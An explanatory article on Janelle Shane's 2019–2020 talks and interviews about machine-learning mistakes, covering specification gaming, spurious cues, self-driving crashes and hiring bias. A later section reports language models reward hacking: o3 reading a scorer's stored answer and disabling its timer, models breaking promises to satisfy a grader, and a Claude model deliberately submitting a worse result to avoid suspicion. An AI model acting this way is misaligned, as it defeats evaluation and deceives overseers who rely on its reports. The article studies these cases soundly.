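# Janelle Shane's interviews, podcasts and book talks on AI weirdness (2019–2020)

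## Who is Janelle Shane, and how did she explain AI to the public in 2019 and 2020?

Janelle Shane is a Colorado-based optics researcher who writes AI Weirdness, a humor blog about the mistakes of machine learning programs. In machine learning, a programmer gives a computer examples or a goal, and the computer finds its own method by trial and error. Her first book, *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You*, came out on 5 November 2019. Around its publication, she explained machine learning on radio and podcasts, in magazines and at conferences, nearly always using examples of programs' absurd mistakes. She argued that trusting simple machines too much was a greater danger than clever machines.

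### From a lecture to a book

Shane came across machine learning by chance. In 2002, as she was starting at Michigan State University, she sat in on a lecture by Erik Goodman, a professor who studied evolutionary algorithms. An evolutionary algorithm scores each design in a population and builds the next generation from altered copies of the best. In Penumbric's *Data, Bias, and ... Giraffes*, an interview from October 2020, she recalled Goodman's stories. One program, used to design a car bumper that would crumple well in a crash, produced a strange, organic-looking shape that worked, though the engineers weren't sure how. Another, meant to find the most stable arrangement of the atoms in a molecule, stacked them all at a single point in space because nobody had ruled that out.

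Shane did not go into AI. *Janelle Shane*, from her speakers' agency, APB Speakers, lists a degree in electrical engineering from Michigan State, a master's in physics from St Andrews and a doctorate from the University of California San Diego. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Artificial intelligence can love you, kill you, but can’t replace you* gives her employer in this period as Boulder Nonlinear Systems. She told Penumbric that she worked as a laser scientist. Her projects included a virtual reality arena for mantis shrimp, whose eyes detect polarized light, and work on experiments bound for the space station.

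Hosts often introduced Shane as an "AI researcher", which is a little misleading. Gizmodo's *What Makes AI So Weird, Good, and Evil* more accurately described her as a scientist who plays with neural networks in her spare time. Shane told Maxwell Neely-Cohen, who interviewed her for *The Believer*, that she had asked herself who she was to write a general book about AI. She eventually decided that a broad view of the field could be an advantage over deep knowledge of a few areas.

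Shane began blogging about AI after seeing cookbook recipes that Tom Brewe had generated with a neural network. A neural network is a machine learning program made of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections. Shane told VentureBeat that she laughed until she cried and wanted more recipes than Brewe had made, so she learned to generate her own. She posted them for a few friends on a blog she had from her doctoral days, which was mostly electron microscope pictures, and strangers started reading it.

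An agent and a publisher had approached her about a book, but she told VentureBeat that she wrote it because her readers were confused. They knew AI as the thing that recommended movies and labeled their photos, and they asked why hers was so bad if AI was supposed to be smart, and whether it was a different kind. She wanted to explain how AI could be smart and still do so badly, and what "smart" could and couldn't mean here. The work took two years, by her count in AI Weirdness' *My TED talk on AI* (2019), which is a long time in this field. She told Gizmodo that one of her biggest worries was writing something that would still hold in five or ten years, so she looked for behavior that had persisted since the early days of AI research. That is a sensible way to choose material, and it also makes it fair to check her claims several years later.

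### Where she spoke

Shane gave her TED talk in Vancouver on 18 April 2019, according to the TED Blog's *Play* (2019), but most people saw it much later, on video. AI Weirdness announced the video on 22 October, the book launch in Denver followed on 6 November, and Glasp's *The danger of AI is weirder than you think* dates the YouTube copy to 13 November.

Several of the other appearances left no transcript. Marketplace's *The recession that wasn't (yet)* (2019) lists a radio segment with her, accompanied by an excerpt from the book. The linguistics podcast Talk the Talk published show notes. Her Talks at Google appearance has a video and a short description, which the librarian Michael Sauers shared with blog readers in *Friday Video*. Curious Minds' *Janelle Shane on How Artificial Intelligence Works* is an undated producer's summary. The podcast Lingthusiasm promised a transcript of its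 episode with Shane, which Podknife's *Making machines learn language* (2020) dates to 17 January, and Shane's own notes on the episode are in AI Weirdness' *Making machines learn language*. Producers' descriptions are good evidence that Shane appeared but not of what she argued, so her views have to come from the transcripts, the printed interviews and her own writing.

The fullest broadcast transcript is *For Better Or Weirder* (2019), from Science Friday, a public radio program that took calls and tweets. Shane's last appearance of the period, *Farewell to Fart* (Shane, 2020), was an invited workshop talk for specialists at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. It covered working with text from very large networks.

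| Date | Appearance | Host or interviewer | Format | Written record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 April 2019 | TED2019 | Chris Anderson and Sarah Kay | Stage talk | Transcript |
| Around 31 October 2019 | Talk the Talk, episode 385 | Daniel Midgley and co-hosts | Podcast | Show notes only |
| 7 November 2019 | Marketplace | Not named | Radio segment | Book excerpt only |
| 8 November 2019 | Science Friday | Ira Flatow | Radio interview | Transcript |
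| November 2019 | Gizmodo | Not named | Edited interview | Published text |
| After November 2019 | *The Believer* | Neely-Cohen | Edited interview | Published text |
| 17 January 2020 | Lingthusiasm, episode 40 | Gretchen McCulloch and Lauren Gawne | Podcast | Description and Shane's notes |
| By 24 January 2020 | Talks at Google | Google | Book talk | Description only; video |
| 18 February 2020 | Brainwaves, University of Colorado Boulder | Andrew Sorensen | Podcast | Transcript |
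| Probably early 2020 | VentureBeat | Not named | Edited interview | Published text |
| No date | Curious Minds, episode 153 | Gayle Allen | Podcast | Description only |
| October 2020 | Penumbric | Not named | Interview | Published text |
| 2020 | NeurIPS workshop | Machine Learning for Creativity and Design | Invited talk | Title only; video |

### What she meant by AI

A Science Friday listener tweeted that the conversation was supposed to be about AI but seemed to be all about machine learning. Shane replied that people use "AI" for several different things, including science-fiction robots and services where remote workers type in the answers. She had to choose one meaning for her book, so she used the one she said many programmers use, in which AI just means machine learning.

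In her TED talk, *The Danger of AI is Weirder Than You Think*, Shane contrasted machine learning with ordinary programming by imagining a pile of robot parts that has to get from one place to another. A traditional programmer writes out the steps for joining the parts into legs, attaching the legs, and moving them in the right order. With machine learning, the programmer supplies only the goal, and the program tries different things, checks how well each one did, and keeps what helped. Nobody may know afterwards what method the program is using, and Shane told Gizmodo that it can take a lot of work to go back and check that it solved the right problem.

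"Trial and error" describes evolutionary algorithms well, but it is a fairly loose description of how neural networks learn. After each guess, the training procedure usually calculates which way to shift every connection to make the next guess a bit better, rather than making blind changes and waiting to see what happens. Shane's point still holds, because in both cases people choose the goal and the computer works out how to reach it.

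Shane was describing narrow AI, programs that do one kind of task, and on Science Friday she placed them closer to toasters than to C-3PO. Her definition excludes general AI, which could handle the range of tasks a person can, and the many older AI programs that consisted of rules people wrote by hand.

### The pickup lines

The experiment behind the book's title dates from the spring of 2017, and Engadget's *This neural network generates weird and adorable pickup lines* (2017) reported it that April. Shane collected pickup lines from around the internet as training data, the examples from which a program learns. She did not enjoy collecting them and described most of them on her blog, as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *This Artificial Neural Network Generates Absurd Pickup Lines*, as "obscene or aggressive, or kind of insulting."

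The network started with no knowledge of English or flirting. Shane said on Science Friday that, as far as it knew, the list could have been groceries in Finnish. Its only task was to predict the next character. Given "Are you a cand", for example, it assigns a probability to every possible next character, compares this prediction with the character that comes next in the training example, and adjusts its connections to make that character more likely in future. Over many rounds it learns spellings, then common words, then sentence patterns. To write something new, it picks a character at random, weighted by its probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Shane had little to do during training except stop it to check its progress, when she might discover that she had loaded her cookie recipes by mistake.

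Among the results that Shane, in *Can AI learn to flirt?*, printed were these:

- "You must be a tringle? Cause you're the only thing here."
- "Are you a candle? Because you're so hot of the looks with you."
- "You look like a thing and I love you."

Shane had expected the program to reproduce the grossness of the data. It didn't, and her explanation is that a network about as complex as a worm's brain couldn't pick up subtleties such as misogyny and bad puns. This seems right to me, but it doesn't spell out the mechanism.

 

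An innuendo works when a word has a second meaning and the reader knows both. The network had only letters to learn from, in a list too short to show how any given word is used elsewhere. It learned the sentence frame "Are you a… Because you're so…" because the list repeats it often. The candle line even has half of a joke, since candles are hot, but the rest of the sentence stops making sense because nothing in the training rewarded the network for having a point.

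In the TED talk, Shane also described an experiment in which a program trained on respectable paint-color names produced crude ones, including "Turdly" and "Gray Pubic". The pickup-line experiment had the opposite result, with innocent lines coming from crude examples. In both cases the program was recombining letters without access to their meaning, so it was only by luck that the pickup lines were sweet.

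### The Science Friday topics

For Science Friday Shane used a different sort of program. A producer sent her a couple of hundred past show topics, most of them two or three words long, and asked for new ones. A network starting from nothing would have learned very little from so short a list, and might simply have copied it back. So she turned to GPT-2, a language model from the company OpenAI. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, and OpenAI had already trained this one on a vast collection of web pages: news, recipe blogs, Harry Potter fan fiction. (Shane said "a couple billion pages" on air. OpenAI's own figure was about eight million.)

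This time she pasted the list into a website called TalkToTransformer without doing any training, and GPT-2 continued it as it would any other text. Flatow read out the results, which included "spider buster", "pigeon foes", "vaporize shoes" and "grass to beard ingredients".

GPT-2 had been trained on enough English to produce real words, rather than ones like "tringles", and to match the format of a list of radio topics. The strangeness now came from how it combined words instead of how it spelled them, and it still couldn't identify what would suit a science program. For Lingthusiasm, Shane gave GPT-2 additional training on more than 70 of the show's transcripts. To keep the result sounding like the hosts, she had to turn down the setting that controls how adventurous its choices are, and, as she recounted in AI Weirdness, the imitation hosts kept telling each other that they couldn't spell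 "soup".

### Jokes as teaching, and as evidence

Shane favored teaching with jokes because anyone can see the mistake. Nobody needs statistics to tell that a recipe calling for shredded bourbon is wrong, whereas an unfair loan decision looks much like a fair one. She told VentureBeat that absurd examples are useful because the program is "messing up something that we all can kind of see", and that the same limitations keep turning up in serious uses. She also thought that people would remember the stories long after they had forgotten her list of principles. The jokes hurt no one, since, as she pointed out to Neely-Cohen, AI doesn't care if you make fun of its grammar.

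VentureBeat's interviewer noted that a reader can tell when a recipe is silly, and asked whether the people who build more serious systems can tell when theirs have failed. Shane answered that the mistakes are of the same sort, and that the question is whether the builders look closely enough to catch them. A recipe generator and a loan program both imitate past examples, which is a good reason to suspect similar faults, but only a test of the loan program can show that it has them.

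Shane's teaching method also depends on programs that fail visibly. In October 2020 she told Penumbric that the newer text generators wrote grammatical, connected and rather boring sentences, and that she had to poke at them until they began "to act non-human again" to get anything interesting. Slides from Northeastern University (2023) showed her 2018 candy-heart messages next to ChatGPT's and described commercial AIs as no longer "bumbling failures" but "confident bullshitters". When Shane repeated the pickup-line experiment with later programs, Vice still counted the line from the primitive 2017 network among the most memorable.

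Shane was open about leaving most outputs out of her blog. She told Neely-Cohen that she picked about one in a hundred and arranged her choices in a deliberate order, because the raw lists were dull. At that rate, a ten-line post is drawn from roughly a thousand lines, and a fault that occurs only one time in a hundred could fill the whole post. The discarded lines might have been competent and bland, or gibberish. Readers can't tell which, so they can't use her examples to judge how often a program fails or whether one program is better than another.

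Shane's anecdotes are good evidence for a modest claim. One pickup line with the word "tringle" is enough to show that a program can learn the form of such lines without learning what a triangle is, and most of what she wanted to teach beginners could also be shown with one example. She asked for much more evidence where the rate of failure matters. She told VentureBeat that companies that say their software is fair should run 10,000 loans or resumes through it and look for trends in all the decisions.

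## Why does an AI that does exactly what it is told go wrong?

In her TED talk, Shane said the danger of AI was "that it's going to do exactly what we ask it to do", and what people ask for is often not quite what they want. The trick of working with AI is therefore to set up the problem so that the request matches what they want. She thought the AI of 2019 was nowhere near smart enough to stop obeying people and take up goals of its own, as AI does in films.

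Shane mostly had in mind programs that took no requests in words. Their makers chose an objective, a measurable score, and training favored whatever raised it. A program games the objective when it scores well in a way its makers did not intend, which researchers also call specification gaming or reward hacking. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, compare it to the story of King Midas, who asked for the golden touch and found that it turned his food to gold too. They also compare it to a student who copies a classmate's homework to get a good mark. The student comparison fits Shane's account less well, because the student knows what the teacher wants.

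### The robot that became a tower

Shane's main example was a pile of robot parts. She said that an AI given only the goal of getting from point A to point B tends to assemble the parts into a tower, which falls over and lands at B.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an evolutionary algorithm designs a robot and scores each design by how far its farthest part reaches.

1. The first designs are random. Most of them twitch on the spot and score about 0.
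2. One has crude legs and shuffles 3 meters. Another is a stiff tower, 5 meters tall, which topples over. Its top lands 5 meters away, so it scores 5.
3. The algorithm makes more copies of the tower than of the walker. Some of the copies come out 6 meters tall and score 6.
4. A better walker needs several joints to move in the right order, while a better tower only needs to be taller. Towers soon take over.

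The program follows its goal exactly as written. If the programmer counted only the distance covered after each body had settled on the ground, the tower would score 0 and the walker would win with its 3 meters.

The real experiment behind the story dates from 1994. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts from researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms, has the fullest retelling. Karl Sims, one of the co-authors, evolved creatures made of connected blocks in a simulated world. He scored them on their average speed over the ground during a life of ten simulated seconds, hoping for clever limbs or snake-like movement. He got tall, rigid bodies that fell over, and some of them somersaulted to keep their speed up. His solution, much like the one above, was to let each creature use up the energy of its starting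 position before its movement began to count.

Shane changed the objective from speed to reaching a point, and her phrase "assembles itself" describes many generations of selection as a single act, but neither change weakens her argument.

Sims needed one correction, but another researcher, Peter Krcah, found that a corrected score can have its own loophole. Krcah wanted creatures that jumped, and first scored them on the greatest height their center of gravity reached. Some grew into towers and stood still. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started out lowest. The winners were long poles with a heavy head, which kicked their foot off the ground and fell head-first, swinging the foot high into the air. By this score, their jumps were nearly ten times better. Shane had already told this story on her blog, in *When algorithms surprise us*, where she called it a robot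 can-can.

### Limits on legs

The talk's next robot came from David Ha, then at Google Brain. In *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design*, Ha (2018) let a simulated two-legged walker learn both the dimensions of its legs and how to use them. Shane told the audience that Ha had to set "very, very strict limits" on leg size, because otherwise the robot only technically reached the end of the obstacle course.

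The limits were looser than that, since each dimension could change by up to 75 percent in either direction. A leg part could end up anywhere from a quarter to one and three-quarter times its original length. On a course with hills, obstacles and pits, the walker that could reshape its legs within these limits solved the task in under 1,400 generations, or 12 hours of computing, while the one with fixed legs took up to 4,600 generations and 40 hours.

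Ha also tried changing the score instead of the limits. To get a robot that used little material, he multiplied its reward by 1 + log(original leg area ÷ new leg area), so legs smaller than the originals increased the reward. On easy ground, the walker shrank its legs to 8 percent of their original area and still passed. On the hard course, where legs that size were too small, it kept 27 percent. The same process that produces falling towers when the score is poorly designed saved material here, because Ha's score rewarded saving it.

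The paper warns that unrealistic designs may appear without the limits, but the examples are in a "Bloopers" section on its companion website. Ha thanks Shane for feedback and conversation, so she probably knew the work first-hand.

### Where the other stories come from

Six more of Shane's stories about gamed objectives appear in the collection by Lehman and colleagues, often with different details.

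| Example | Shane's version | Version in Lehman and colleagues | Kind of record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | An AI told to sort a list deleted it | A repair program made a faulty sorter return an empty list | Experiment, with a cited source |
| Tic-tac-toe | A program won all its games by crashing its opponents | It won a lot of games that way | Recollection of a 1997 class tournament |
| Lens | 50 feet thick | Over 20 meters thick, or about 66 feet | Experiment, with a cited paper |
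| Molecule | All the atoms at a single point | The same, with carbon atoms | Recollection, with no paper cited |
| Math errors | Simulated creatures harvested energy from them | Sims's swimmers twitched small body parts | Experiment, with cited papers |
| Floor glitch | Robots moved faster by glitching into the floor | Soft robots of very few cells vibrated along the ground | Experiment, with a cited paper |

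The lens may be a different one, or the figure may have shrunk as the story was retold. The story of the atoms is very likely the one Shane heard in Goodman's lecture, since William Punch, who tells it in the collection, also worked at Michigan State. Punch adds that the physicists changed their model to forbid atoms from sharing a point, the algorithm then broke another physical law, and the physicists gave up on the collaboration.

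The sorting story changed most in the retelling. Shane told VentureBeat that the AI had been given a list of numbers to sort. In fact the AI was GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software, and MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a sorting program that sometimes failed. The tests checked only whether the output was in order, and an empty list has no numbers out of order, so a program that always returned an empty list passed every test. In a separate experiment, one of GenProg's candidate repairs deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the test then gave full marks to every candidate. Shane may have blended the two experiments.

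Students in Risto Miikkulainen's graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One entry was an evolved neural network that encoded moves in a way that let it choose squares enormously far away. Opponents enlarged the board in their memory to fit such a move, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited. The network needed no plan to crash them, because a network that happened to play this way won, and the algorithm bred from winners.

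The math errors come from shortcuts that simulators take to save computation. A simulator calculates motion in small steps of time, and Sims's first one used the Euler method, which assumes that an object's current speed and direction hold until the next step. The error is tiny for slow movement, but errors can pile up when movement is very fast. Creatures that rapidly twitched small body parts shot through the water at speeds that real physics would not allow. In the later soft-robot experiment, by Nick Cheney and others, the simulator took longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Bodies evolved to have only a few cells, sank into the ground between steps, and got an extra push when the simulator forced them back out.

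Shane told New Atlas that such programs are less like people than like microbes, which live off whatever energy they find. The comparison is good because a microbe can grow in sunlight without knowing what sunlight is.

These stories show that gaming happens in many laboratories and with many kinds of task, but not how often, because Lehman and colleagues picked their favorites from 90 submissions. Some of the stories also appear in *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a master list compiled by the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna. That adds little, because she gathered its entries from existing lists, including the one by Lehman and colleagues.

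### Recommending conspiracy theories

Near the end of the talk, Shane turned from simulated robots to the AIs that recommend content on Facebook and YouTube. She said they are designed to increase clicks and views, and one way they do this is by recommending conspiracy theories and bigotry. They have no concept of what the content is or what recommending it might lead to. She made a similar point to Gizmodo about YouTube, saying that its AI's goal of increasing viewing time led people into a "conspiracy theory rabbit hole".

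Shane's account combines two claims. The first is that the system learns to raise a measure of engagement, and that this measure doesn't count a conspiracy video as worse than a cooking video. The second is that the system leads people to watch conspiracy videos they would not otherwise have watched. Shane offered no measurements for the second claim in either place, and it doesn't follow from the first. People who like conspiracy videos will seek them out, subscribe to the channels and click on more, and a system that follows their tastes will recommend more of the same. An audit therefore has to compare what YouTube recommends to viewers with and without that history. An experiment would go further and change the recommendations for randomly chosen viewers to see whether what they watch changes.

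Better evidence for the mechanism comes from a different setting. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2018 collection, retells an accident at OpenAI. A team had trained a language model too hard to get high scores from a second program, which rated how positive a text was. The model steered every story to a wedding party, though nobody had asked for weddings, just as presumably nobody at YouTube had asked for conspiracies. The second program apparently rated weddings with the most confidence, so a wedding was the most reliable way to get a high score.

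This makes Shane's example plausible, but it doesn't show how much conspiracy content YouTube's system promotes, or to whom. As she told it, the example illustrates her argument more than it provides evidence for it.

### Is the trouble that AI doesn't understand?

Shane told Gizmodo that an AI "isn't smart enough to understand the contents of what you're asking for", so it may solve the wrong problem. She said on Science Friday that AIs also lack the common sense to question a bad directive.

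The programs Shane was discussing obviously didn't understand their tasks, and Sims's creatures did not know what walking was for. But it is less clear that their ignorance caused the trouble. Even if one of them had somehow understood exactly what Sims wanted, the algorithm would still have bred from the ones that fell over as long as he kept the same score. Lack of understanding explains why no creature pointed out the flaw in the assignment, but the flaw was that the score rewarded falling over.

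These explanations were hard to tell apart in 2019, because the programs that gamed their objectives also understood nothing. Language models have since made it possible to distinguish them.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by METR, which tests advanced AI models, describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 had to write fast code for a graphics chip. o3 wrote code that searched the scoring program's memory for the answer it had already computed, returned that answer, and disabled the part that would have measured the time properly. METR then asked o3 ten times whether its plan kept to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

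A model that can recognize cheating afterwards may not have thought of it as cheating at the time. But o3 also discussed such tricks in its written reasoning in other runs, and telling it in advance not to cheat made little difference. In one task, METR added instructions to solve the problem as intended, or not to cheat, and ran each version 20 times. The model still planned to game the score in most runs. It did so in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt said the work would help scientists and have real-world consequences.

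This was far from o3's usual behavior. METR caught it gaming in 0.7 percent of runs across one large set of tasks, and more than 43 times as often in a second set, perhaps because there it could read the whole scoring program. On some tasks o3 also reliably judged its shortcuts to be what the user wanted, so Shane's explanation still fits some of the cases, but not the ten "no" answers. METR's human testers understood the tasks as well and stood to earn money for high scores, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way, so something besides understanding kept the others honest.

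*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked more directly at what drives such behavior. The researchers took versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training, made two copies of each, and trained the copies further on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

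| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The two copies differed only in the beliefs they had learned from the documents, so those beliefs must have caused the gap, which grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training. Before it had seen any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as it did when it believed the grader rewarded finishing. These were not the models OpenAI released, and the result covers one kind of promise in one kind of task. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model goes wrong because it can't tell what its makers want, since this model had learned from the documents what they wanted and mostly did what it thought would score.

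Understanding can even help a model game its objective. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation in which a Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

A stronger search for high scores also finds loopholes that weaker ones miss. Dharna and colleagues describe a program that learned to play the dungeon game NetHack with rewards based on a language model's assessment of progress. Its task was to find a character called the Oracle, several levels down, and it succeeded in a record 40 percent of attempts without ever leaving the first level. It used a trick that earlier programs had not found. It ate a yellow mold that causes hallucinations, which make every monster change its appearance at random, and waited until a monster beside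 it looked like the Oracle.

### What is left of "exactly what we ask"

For evolved robots, "what we ask" in Shane's slogan could only mean the score, because they were given nothing else. A language model is scored during training and given instructions in words afterwards, and the two can conflict. One of the five principles in Shane's book, as she gives it in an extract, is that AI will do exactly what you tell it to, or at least try its best. METR's runs contradict this if telling an AI means instructing it, but she was about right if it means rewarding it, and also about right that AI takes the path of least resistance, another of her principles.

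Shane told Penumbric in October 2020 that a text generator invents facts because training rewards it for sounding right, not for being right. This explanation doesn't depend on how much the program understands, and it has held up better than the explanation that AI isn't smart enough.

Shane's contrast between real AI, which does what it is told, and disobedient movie robots has held up less well. The late version of o3 acted to satisfy its grader even when that conflicted with what its developers wanted, and its reasoning sometimes mentioned the conflict. This is much milder than a robot uprising, but the model still wasn't doing what it was told.

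Her practical advice to put the work into setting up the problem still holds. METR warns that if developers punish a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, they may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor can't see. It suggests using the monitor to find the loophole and then fixing the score, as Sims did with his towers. Sims had an easier job because anyone can see that a falling tower isn't walking, while it can take an expert to tell whether a very fast program is clever or cheating.

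## How does AI pick up the wrong lesson, or human prejudice, from its data?

In her TED talk, Shane said that people often accidentally tell AI to do the wrong thing through the data they give it. A programmer can reread a badly chosen score, like the one that rewarded falling towers, but may not notice unintended instructions in training data. A program that learns from examples will use whatever helps it match the right answers, including things its makers never noticed.

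The crude paint-color names are a mild case. The program could learn from Shane's list what paint names look like, but not which words to avoid. The same thing happened with a program trained on more than 1,600 ice cream flavors collected by coders at Kealing Middle School. It proposed "Strawberry Cream Disease" because nothing in a list of real flavors indicates that people don't want disease in a dessert.

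### Fingers and rulers

Shane's best-known example of an AI learning the wrong cue involves the tench, a large fish. As she told it, researchers trained an AI to identify tench in pictures, checked which part of the picture it was using, and found that it was human fingers.

The finding comes from Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. They trained networks on ImageNet, a huge collection of labeled photographs in which the tench is one of a thousand categories, and designed the networks to be easy to inspect. Each network scores small patches of a picture for every category, using patches at most 33 pixels across in a picture 224 pixels across. It then averages the scores and picks the category with the highest average, so the researchers could see exactly how much each patch contributed. For the tench, the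 strongest evidence often came from fingers against a greenish background, since people tend to hold the fish up like a trophy.

Shane explained that the AI didn't know the fingers weren't part of the fish. That is fair, and this network was also limited because it averaged the patches, which discards any information about how they fit together. Ordinary networks don't have that limit. But when Brendel and Bethge covered the patches that mattered most to their own network, four ordinary networks also lost more confidence than when random patches were covered. The deeper ones were less affected. This suggests that ordinary networks rely on similar parts of a picture, although the comparison wasn't specifically about tench.

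A wrong cue like this is hard to notice if the test photographs also show anglers holding their fish, because fingers will help the network there too and its accuracy will look fine. But it may miss a tench photographed in a pond, or mistake a carp for a tench when somebody is holding it.

In a higher-stakes example, Shane told Gizmodo that Stanford researchers had trained a program to recognize skin cancer, then discovered that it was looking for rulers instead of tumors. Many of the training pictures included a ruler for scale. Presumably doctors are more likely to measure a growth that worries them, so a ruler would be a sign that a doctor was already suspicious.

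Shane didn't name a paper or a program, so her anecdote about the rulers may not be about the famous Stanford system described in *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues, *Nature*, 2017). Nor does it establish that rulers affected that system's published results. A direct test would be to add rulers to pictures of harmless moles, remove them from pictures of tumors, and see whether the diagnoses change. On Science Friday, Flatow praised a program that he said had beaten doctors at spotting melanoma "because it was told how to look for them". Shane agreed that medical AI had promise but didn't mention the rulers, which would have been a good reply.

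Newer programs still make this kind of mistake. In a later interview, Scientific American's *Please Don’t Ask AI If Something Is Poisonous*, Shane discussed a giraffe born without spots at a Tennessee zoo in 2023. Image-labeling programs described its coat as spotted. The internet had hardly any pictures of spotless giraffes, so until then "giraffe" had been a nearly perfect cue for "spots".

### Two car crashes

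Shane also blamed confused AI for many of the failures of self-driving cars. Her example was a fatal crash in 2016. She said the driver had used Tesla's Autopilot on "city streets" instead of the highway, and a truck had driven out in front of the car. The AI had learned to recognize trucks from behind, as they appear on highways, so it apparently mistook the side of this one for a road sign that the car could safely drive under.

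The US National Transportation Safety Board's findings on the crash support only part of this account. *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the board's report, places the crash on a rural four-lane divided highway near Williston, Florida, where the car was doing 74 mph in a 65 mph zone. Shane was right that the driver was using Autopilot where Tesla advised against it. The manual reserved automatic steering for highways with entry and exit ramps, and this one had ordinary intersections and driveways. The software did not enforce that advice. It classed the road as "preferred" and would have allowed speeds of up to 90 mph.

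The road sign in Shane's version probably comes from Tesla. The company told Electrek that the automatic brakes hadn't fired because of the truck's high white side combined with a radar signature much like an overhead sign's. According to an unnamed person quoted in *Tesla looking at cameras, radar in Florida crash* (2016), Tesla's engineers had two theories in late July 2016. Either the cameras and radar both missed the truck, or the cameras missed it and the computer discarded the radar signal as false, perhaps from an overpass or a sign. Shane's version differs from both theories because the system mistakes the truck for a sign in the camera image.

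The NTSB concluded that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path, and that the system had not identified this one. This was normal at the time, as federal regulators asked a dozen manufacturers and found that none had designed its system to brake for crossing traffic. The Robot Report published a statement, apparently from Tesla's supplier Mobileye, that automatic emergency braking was built to prevent rear-end collisions. Shane was therefore close when she said that the AI expected to see trucks from behind, but this was a known limit of the design rather than an unexpected effect of the training images.

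The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the trip and detected hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. The crash is better evidence for Shane's warning about trusting simple machines too much than for her point about image recognition.

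The other crash came up on Science Friday, where Flatow said that an Uber self-driving car had killed a pedestrian because nobody had told its software that pedestrians could be outside crosswalks. Shane replied that this was "a heck of a thing to tell a self-driving car". She added that there were other mistakes, since a car that can't identify an object should perhaps brake anyway.

The broadcast was on 8 November 2019, three days after the NTSB released more than 400 pages of documents. These showed that Uber hadn't programmed the car to recognize and react to jaywalkers (Fortune, 2019), but they did not assign a cause. The NTSB did that on 19 November in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which confirmed that the design made no allowance for jaywalkers. But the car had detected Elaine Herzberg well before it hit her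 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected her by radar and classed her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Classed her as an unknown object and assumed she was still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "unknown" several times |
| 2.6 | Classed her as a bicycle, soon expected to continue along the next lane |
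| 1.5 | Classed her as unknown again and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Recognized an emergency and held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |

Every time the label changed, the software discarded its record of where Herzberg had been, so it never detected that she was walking across the road. Uber's engineers had written that rule. They had also added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake hard. If the software had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, it could have predicted her path from her movement, even though she was jaywalking. The software learned none of this from training data, and "wasn't told" leaves most of it out. Shane's aside about braking for unidentified objects was a better diagnosis.

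According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that the operator, whose job was to watch the road, had been distracted by her phone. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors.

### Copying people's decisions

Shane explained prejudice in AI much as she explained the fingers and the rulers. Her main example was a résumé-sorting program that Amazon developed and then abandoned. She said in the TED talk that Amazon had trained it on the résumés of people it had hired. The program learned to avoid candidates who had gone to women's colleges, or whose résumés included the word "women", as in "Society of Women Engineers". Technically, it did what Amazon had asked, which was to pick the sort of people Amazon had picked before. Shane explained how the bias worked but never said how much lower the program scored women.

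The comparison with the fish is helpful, but the two problems need different fixes. The photographs labeled "tench" did show tench, so adding pictures of tench in ponds would teach a network to stop relying on fingers. Amazon's examples recorded people's decisions. If those people favored men, a program that marks women down is predicting their decisions correctly, and adding more years of the same records will only reinforce the pattern. Shane told Penumbric that such programs are "rewarded for implementing racism", and here the program is rewarded for matching the data accurately.

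Deleting race and gender from the data often fails to remove the prejudice because of proxies, which are other pieces of data that reveal those traits. Suppose that a bank's loan officers spent years refusing most Black applicants, in a city where Black and white residents live in different neighborhoods. A program trained on those decisions, without data on race, will still detect that refusals cluster in certain ZIP codes, and it can reproduce most of the old decisions by refusing people who live there. Shane also mentioned the applicant's college as a proxy. She said that with Amazon's program, extracurricular activities and even subtle differences in word choice revealed which applicants were women, and the engineers found it very hard to stop the program from using all these proxies.

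This is why Shane distrusted companies that say their program can't be biased because they never told it anyone's race. She told Gizmodo that this claim is "the first sign that you have to worry", since the company probably hasn't checked whether the program found a shortcut. Her suspicion would be unfair to a company that left race out and then tested the results. But companies still need to test, and leaving race out may make that harder, because nobody can compare how a program treats two groups without knowing who belongs to each.

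### Testing for bias

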